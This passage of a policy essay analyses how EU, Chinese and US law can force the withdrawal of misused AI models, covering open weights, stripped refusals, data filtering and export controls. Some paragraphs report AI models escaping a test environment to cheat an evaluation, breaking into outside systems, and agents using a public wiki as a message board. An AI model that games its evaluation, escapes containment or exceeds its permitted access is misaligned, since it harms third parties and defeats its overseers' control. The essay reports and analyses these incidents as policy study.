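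Developers can also watch what people do in public. The framework recommends tracking modified versions on the platforms and sharing warnings between companies. In the 10a Labs study, for example, the applications people built revealed more than the models, whose pages seldom explain what anyone uses them for. The study found 110 applications that mentioned Telegram, where people without technical skills can use an uncensored model through a chat. This kind of monitoring can't detect attackers who publish nothing.

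### Leaving dangerous material out

Since refusals are easy to remove, some developers filter the training data so that the model contains less dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock. The framework calls this one of the most durable defences. It cites studies from 2025 in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models made safe only after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks.

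"Unlearning", which is meant to erase selected knowledge from a model after training, has worked less well. In the research the framework cites, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples reversed the effects of leading methods. A newer approach puts selected abilities into separate parts of a model, which the developer can withhold at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. The framework also reports that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards widens as models get larger.

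The Chinese company Moonshot filtered material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

This is a modest result for anyone worried about misuse. One likely reason is that repairing programs and attacking them require many of the same skills. Filtering training data may work better for knowledge that has few other uses, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. Researchers don't yet fully understand which training material produces which ability. A user can also give a filtered model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a search tool.

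Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything it never learned. By 11 November, the uploader of the removed GLM-5.3 version was advertising an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face. This Kimi version presumably refuses less, but it would need further training to make up the missing 9.5 points.

Filtering has to happen before the weights are released, and so does any real withdrawal. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). During those 12 days it could still have withheld the weights. Z.AI also held back GLM-5.3's weights until it had let vetted security partners test the model, then opened wider access, and finished its safety evaluations. But it couldn't take the weights back when stripped versions appeared.

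### Why publish weights at all?

Z.AI helped write the framework, so it is hardly a neutral source on open weights, but the benefits it describes are real. Outsiders can study how a model works, and they can check its developer's safety claims by attacking it with the same tools a criminal would have. Defenders can adapt a model to their own systems and examine an intrusion without sending confidential data to another company. Small firms can build on a capable model without paying for its training, which makes it harder for a few large companies to control the market.

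Independence has become a stronger argument for open-weight models since the suspension of Fable 5, because nobody else can switch off a model that a customer runs on its own computers. That is probably a large part of the appeal of these models to customers outside the United States.

The danger a release adds depends on what people can already get. Publishing a model no better than several already available changes little, even if criminals use it. The risk is greatest when an open model is the first to offer a dangerous ability to everyone. By this standard, GLM-5.3 deserved its careful release. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set once its safeguards were gone.

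### The lag behind hosted models

Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best hosted models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. UK AISI put the gap at four to eight months for 2025. Both estimates predate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have changed. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that open-weight models were "getting almost as good", though his company sells protection against them.

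The lag limits what anyone can achieve by withdrawing a hosted model. If open models reach the same level some months after its release, the withdrawal can keep the ability from the public only for whatever remains of that period:

| Age of the hosted model when withdrawn | Time left if open models trail by 4 months | Time left if they trail by 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days, like Fable 5 | About 4 months | About 8 months |
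| 3 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 6 months | None | 2 months |
| 1 year | None | None |

These are upper limits, because an attacker may find another hosted model the same day. But four months would help defenders. Serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average in Project Glasswing, so maintainers could fix many of them before an equally capable open model arrived. The same withdrawal a year after launch would mostly inconvenience honest customers.

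The lag hardly matters to propagandists, because older models are good enough for them. Someone with only a laptop may have to wait longer than the table suggests, since the largest open models need expensive hardware. About 41% of the uncensored models in the 10a Labs study were small enough for laptops and home graphics cards. People can also pay a company to run an uncensored model for them, and that company can at least close their accounts. If they run the model themselves, the provider that withdrew its hosted model has lost its only way to monitor them.

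## What can European and Chinese authorities order?

Microsoft, Runway and Civitai took models down without a government order. In the European Union, authorities can now order such withdrawals under the AI Act, which has two sets of rules. One covers finished AI systems and is enforced mainly by national authorities. The other covers general-purpose AI models, and only the European Commission can enforce it.

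### AI systems on the market

The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Ordinary chatbots and coding tools, which produced most of the malware and propaganda described earlier, aren't classed as high-risk. But one high-risk category relevant to disinformation covers systems intended to influence how people vote, if voters see the output directly.

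Suppose a company sells political parties a chatbot that argues for their candidate. Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the chatbot's performance for as long as it is in use. If the chatbot starts giving voters the wrong election date, this probably counts as a serious incident, because it interferes with a fundamental right. Article 73 requires the company to report a serious incident within 15 days to the authority of the country where it happened. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

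Article 20 requires the company to act without waiting for instructions. As soon as the company has reason to think the chatbot breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the chatbot and tell its customers. If it doesn't, the national authority can investigate under Article 79 and order the same steps, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. After that, the authority can ban or restrict the chatbot in its own country. The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none of them objects, the other countries must restrict it too.

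Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. This helps against misuse because attackers find methods that nobody foresaw when writing the requirements. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 83* page, an authority can also take a system off the market for much smaller failings, such as missing documents or incorrect safety marks, if the provider doesn't correct them in time.

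The company with the campaign chatbot doesn't have to follow the high-risk rules yet. According to the law firm WSGR, the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by certain other EU laws. The monitoring and reporting duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before then.

Even then, they will suit malfunctions better than misuse. If a criminal uses a model to write ransomware and encrypts a hospital's files, the model may not malfunction, and its provider may never hear about the attack. Lawyers could also dispute whether the attack is an "incident" involving the AI system.

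National authorities also have little power over the best-known chatbots. When one company makes both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT and Claude, the European Commission's AI Office handles enforcement (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

### The Commission's powers over models

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The risks include cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so these duties cover malware and at least some propaganda. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading providers have signed, adds deadlines for incident reports, such as five days for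 a serious cybersecurity breach.

The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If these aren't enough, the Commission has four formal powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to check compliance |
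| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or there may be a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

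The European Commission's power to evaluate models is broader than the table shows. Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and anything else the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see which tests the evaluators run.

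Before requesting measures under Article 93, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Most cases will probably end this way, since both sides avoid a long legal fight.

Article 93 sets a lower bar for withdrawing a model, the harshest measure, than for adding safeguards. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, a request for new safeguards requires an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while a request to withdraw the model need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for new safeguards.

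A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also describes a lower limit of 1% for withholding information, but the text on ai-act-law.eu's page *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the same limit for all these offences.

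The procedural regulation of July 2026 added a faster route for urgent cases with a risk of serious damage. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This is the nearest European equivalent of the American order against Fable 5, but the Commission would need at least a preliminary finding that the provider had broken the Act. Evidence of a bypass would not be enough, because the Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks, not to build safeguards that nobody can bypass. A provider might also argue in court that the Commission can't create such a power in a procedural regulation, since Article 93 mentions only requests.

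### The first four months

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, so misuse was only part of the AI Office's early work.

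In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report promptly.

On 11 September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The law had contained this power since 2024, but Cornelißen thinks the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

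By October, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

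The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to people Bloomberg interviewed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No model is publicly known to have left the European market because of the AI Act.

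### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did so to cheat on their evaluation.

In a separate case that summer, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Neither case involved a user misusing a released model, but they are the first test of the Commission's powers. The result will affect how early it can intervene.

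The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption clearly applies. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one its developer has put into service. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply to testing itself, but becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, according to the summary of the dispute in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

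Scannell's reading fits the wording better. The exemption depends on whether the model was on the market, not on where the damage occurred. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but by these the drafters meant planned trials, not escapes. The exemption would be harder to rely on if OpenAI was already supplying one of the models in Europe.

The Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Under the European Commission's guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can also count as being on the market when its provider uses it in its own system. The exception for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. This rule helps the Commission only if the company had put the model into use, because a model under test isn't obviously in service.

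OpenAI could also point out that the Hugging Face break-in happened before 2 August, when the power to impose fines took effect. By then, providers of newer models had already been subject to their duties for a year. WSGR notes that providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. That leaves a gap for misuse that doesn't need the newest models, such as propaganda.

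If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can demand documents about a model on the day of its release but not about a dangerous test the week before. The Commission reasonably wants to close that gap, but amending the law would be safer than interpreting it too broadly. A fine that a court later overturned would weaken the AI Office in more ordinary cases.

### Grok and the ban on undressing tools

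The Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 under an older law, the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

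The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and order interim measures in urgent cases. If a serious infringement continues and endangers people's lives or safety, the Commission can ask national authorities to seek a court order blocking the service, initially for four weeks. But the investigation was still open in early December, eleven months after the images spread. In an earlier case against X, over matters such as its verification badges and advertising records, the Commission took two years to impose a €120 million fine.

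The platform rules apply to X because of its size, but they would be harder to apply to Grok's separate app and website.

The EU has since banned tools of this kind directly. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They concern intimate images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than twice the one for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

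The ban is easy to apply to an app sold for undressing people, but harder to apply to a general image generator, which most people use for other purposes. Regulators will have to decide how good a general generator's safeguards must be. They can at least compare it with the competing systems that refused Reuters' test requests.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or better enforcement of its existing rules. The ban seems worth having because it also covers small apps that are not part of any large platform. But the Commission already had enough power to act against Grok on X in January.

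### Liability for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive could make it expensive to leave a dangerous model on the market, though it won't take the model off. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that appear later if the product is still under its control, as a hosted model is.

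The directive won't help many victims of misuse. It covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so the customers the fraud ring cheated couldn't use it to recover their money from the model's provider. A woman who became ill after strangers shared altered pictures of her might have a better claim, though she would have to show that weak safeguards are a defect. The directive also exempts free open-source software that a developer supplies outside any business.

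The directive could also discourage voluntary withdrawals, because courts may take a recall into account when deciding whether a product was defective. A provider may therefore worry that pausing a model as a precaution would give claimants evidence. But leaving the model available after a clear warning would usually be riskier, since more people could then have a claim.

### China's duty to stop, correct and report

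China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, report to the authorities, and correct the model, for instance by retraining it. If someone uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn them, limit functions or end access, and it must keep records and report the case. Authorities can suspend the service of a provider that refuses to correct a violation, and can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Since September 2025, providers have had to label generated content. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours.

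China's duties require quicker action and are broader than the European ones, and they directly address misuse by individual users. But illegal content in China includes much political speech that would be lawful in Europe, so the duty to report users also serves censorship. The 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing model weights for users elsewhere.

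### Practical and legal obstacles

The AI Office has few people to supervise AI models. Before its powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan puts the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A unit of about 40 can write to 30 companies but can't closely examine every new model, because the leading providers each release several a year.

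The Commission can bring in outside experts as evaluators, and can choose them directly from a panel of 60 it has appointed (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Before appointing anyone, it must consider whether that person has had contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but many of the people who know how to attack a leading model have recently worked for the companies that make them.

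Until August, European authorities also depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, about three months after its release (see Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). The power to demand access should shorten such delays if the AI Office has enough staff to use it.

A European withdrawal would also apply only in Europe, because providers could block access there without switching the model off worldwide. European users could try a VPN, as many Italians considered doing in 2023, and a gang outside Europe could use the model against a hospital in Lisbon without one. Honest European customers would bear most of the inconvenience, unless the provider chose to repair or withdraw the model everywhere.

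Open weights are an even bigger problem, because a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Requests under Article 93 also go to the provider, not to the platforms that host other copies. The Commission could have the provider close its official download page in Europe, which might keep established companies from adopting the model.

The rules apply to anyone who supplies a model in the EU, wherever they are based. The threat of a fine is serious for a company with European offices and many European customers. A developer that publishes weights from abroad and sells nothing in Europe has much less to lose, and the Commission might struggle to collect a fine. Enforcement against American companies also has political consequences. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act, and a recall of a leading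 American model would probably provoke more.

Providers also have rights that slow the process down. Under the procedural regulation, a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the evidence. The recital reproduced by Springlex adds the safeguards of the EU's general market surveillance law, including a statement of the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond. By comparison, Anthropic says the US government gave it 90 minutes and no details.

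A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. It is less clear whether a provider can challenge a request under Article 93 before the Commission fines it for refusing. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a provider that wants to keep its model available in the meantime has to ask the court to suspend the decision.

These rights protect companies from orders based on rumour or politics. The delay they cause is acceptable when the Commission is deciding on a fine, but is a greater problem when it is deciding on a withdrawal. If a case took as long as the earlier one against X, open models would probably catch up with the model in question before the case ended. The power to order interim measures is therefore the most likely to matter against a fast-moving threat, but the Commission has not yet used it.

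## What can United States authorities order, and on what legal ground?

By early December 2026, Congress had not given any federal agency a general power to take an AI model off the market because people misuse it. The European Commission, by contrast, can have a model withdrawn under a law written for AI.

Regulators of some other products can order recalls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a manufacturer to recall a dangerous car, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can do the same for many household goods. But the commission's statute covers "articles" sold to consumers, a term that poorly describes a chatbot. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act helps people whose photographs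 Grok altered, but it doesn't provide for withdrawing the model.

An official who wants a model withdrawn therefore has to use a law written for another purpose. In June 2026, the administration used export law.

### A licence requirement by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive goods, software and technology need an export licence. It normally publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce doesn't publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

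The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Deliberately breaking export rules is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why Anthropic complied within hours and raised its objections later.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817, is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

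The second ground is far narrower than the order, which also covers people who don't work for Chinese military intelligence, such as a programmer in Toronto. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about hostile services, but they know of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The first ground isn't tied to particular countries, so it could support a broader control, but only if giving someone access to a model counts as an export.

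Export law is also poorly suited to countering misuse because it applies only to foreigners. The order did not prohibit an American ransomware gang from using Fable 5. Americans lost access to the model only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality.

Anthropic's customers might also have had to check nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company may need to keep its foreign employees from using a controlled model even indirectly, for instance through a sales tool that sends requests to it. Many companies probably don't know which model each of their tools uses, especially when tools switch to the newest model automatically.

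### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export rules also cover some sharing of technology within the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in Boston, the rules can treat this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Citizens and permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign for this purpose.

Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal framework was "at least" plausible on its face, but he did not conclude that the order was lawful. He distinguished three things the government might be trying to control, and the legal case differs for each.

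| What counts as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Users of a hosted model never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who could obtain them | Commerce's letter named the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Commerce has long treated remote use of software as a service |

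The weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. A control on weights alone, however, would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein notes that they might include the people needed to fix the bypass.

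The argument that a model's answers can be exports is more inventive. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking software is controlled. A model that explains how to build such software might therefore export technology each time it does so. The Harvard essay objects that Commerce did not say which controlled items it was worried about. Commerce also barred access before the model had given the answers in question.

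The order can cover ordinary users only if any use of the model is an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology isn't one. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The firm adds that companies rely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June.

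Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to it begins to resemble a gradual transfer of the technology.

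The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer converts into object code it can run. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from it. The essay argues that a chatbot's answers likewise shouldn't count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation.

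The comparison is imperfect because someone who distils a model gets some of the abilities the government wants to protect, and Anthropic says laboratories have already done this on a large scale. But distillation takes an enormous number of requests. The risk of it could justify limiting how many requests a customer may make, and perhaps banning particular laboratories, but it is a poor reason to bar a Canadian who asks a dozen questions a day.

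The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exception for widely disseminated software. This seems weaker than the other objections because, although Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public, nobody outside the company had received the software. Anthropic would have to argue that the public already had the model while also arguing that users receive nothing when they use it.

The exception suits open-weight models much better. The Biden rule did not cover published weights, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says this is because they cannot be contained after release. As a result, export law is most useful against companies that do not publish their weights, which are also best able to monitor misuse.

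The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive because, if officials thought a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop the exports first and settle the technical dispute later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it assumes there was an export to stop. The critics seem to have the better argument on whether there was one, mainly because Commerce's own published advice supports them.

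Another legal basis would not obviously help. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, lets the president restrict a wider range of transactions, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers might qualify. A related order on foreign threats to American information technology mainly concerns products coming into the country, so it would suit a Chinese model better than an American one. The Commerce Department used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

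Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two tests for when the government should control a model. Under the first, it would control a model only if the model gave an adversary something not already available elsewhere. Anthropic made this kind of argument in defence of Fable 5. Under the second, it would control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models had the same ability. The second test would cover nearly every leading model, but Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards it because they wouldn't have to track what other models can do. Commerce has not said which test it applied in June.

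### A customer's lawsuit and an unfinished bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and is an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argues that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, and that the model is informational material. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also signalled it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it.

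Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That claim is hard to believe, because the tool had been available for three days. The wording is partly a legal requirement, though, because a court normally grants an injunction only if the harm is irreparable.

The case faces two larger obstacles. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the law that courts ordinarily apply when reviewing federal agencies. Legion therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the constitution, which is harder than showing that it acted unreasonably. The government also lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the judge may find nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that Commerce could send the same letter again. No ruling has been reported,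 and without one the next provider to receive such a letter will have the same doubts about whether it is lawful.

Congress may settle part of the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security control remote access to items already under export rules. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsors want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips over the internet that they aren't allowed to buy.

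Under the definition described in Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), remote access means a foreign person using an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. On its face, that could include a French student in Boston using a model that runs on a computer in Virginia. The House bill, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, would let BIS impose a control where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to establish that the model itself is a controlled item. The Senate's version might not cover a chatbot, because it is aimed at cloud infrastructure, which IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says the bill defines too narrowly.

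Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power today, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. The point is fair but not decisive, because legislators also write bills to remove doubt. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, more cautiously says that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address remote access.

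The Senate had not voted on the Remote Access Security Act by 30 July. Freshfields thought it might pass as part of the annual defence bill, but Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported in September that the defence bill was delayed until after the November elections. The export measures Roll Call described in the defence bill concern chips and chipmaking machines. No report of the Act becoming law has followed.

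### Malware, falsehood and the First Amendment

Even a clear statute would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to accept that argument at that stage of the case, and the parties later settled.

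People who use models have their own free speech rights. A campaigner who drafts a leaflet with Claude and hands it out is exercising those rights, just as if she had written it on a typewriter. A ban on using models for political writing would therefore restrict her speech, whether or not a court decides that Claude's output is itself protected.

Malware is easier to restrict because it does its damage by running, whether or not anybody reads it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code can do. The following year, another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not its ideas.

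Disinformation works by persuading people, so a rule against it restricts speech because of its message. A court will usually uphold such a rule only if the government has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down even a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Fraud and defamation are exceptions because those lies cause specific harms that the law has long recognised.

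A California case shows how strictly courts apply this to generated material. In 2024 the state banned deceptive AI-made content about candidates in the months before an election. A man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge struck down the law in August 2025. The judge also struck down a companion law requiring large platforms to remove such content, on the separate ground that federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

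A restriction is more likely to survive in court if the government's reason for it is unrelated to the views people express. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted the government's concern that China might collect Americans' data through the app, which did not depend on what the videos contained. By the same reasoning, a court might allow the government to order the withdrawal of a model that can hack into hospitals' computers, even if people also use it to write leaflets. But the government would have to show that it wasn't restricting much more speech than necessary, and a judge could ask why it hadn't just required the provider to block the hacking.

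The government's motive would also matter. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order against a company he was already fighting. If a court found that officials had punished Anthropic for its views, it might strike down the order despite the danger of the bypass. Private pressure wouldn't avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech that the officials couldn't ban themselves.

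### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required several companies to destroy their models, a stronger measure than suspending them.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used some of its users' photographs to develop face-recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and that it had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. A settlement completed in 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photographs of former users, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

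The reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it obtained by deceiving people. This could justify an order against an image model built on improperly collected photographs, but not against a properly trained model that a fraudster later misuses.

In 2024 the FTC acted more directly against misuse. Rytr's AI writing tool had a feature that generated customer reviews, and some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands. The FTC argued that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive consumers, and in December 2024 it prohibited the company from selling any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman the next month, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. It said that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

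The reversal of the Rytr order makes a similar federal case unlikely for now. That is a pity in some ways, because the order removed one feature and left the rest of the product alone. But there was little evidence of how many of the generated reviews were false or had ever been published. The FTC has a stronger legal case when a provider deceives its own customers, for example by advertising safeguards that it doesn't have.

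### State reports and federal promises

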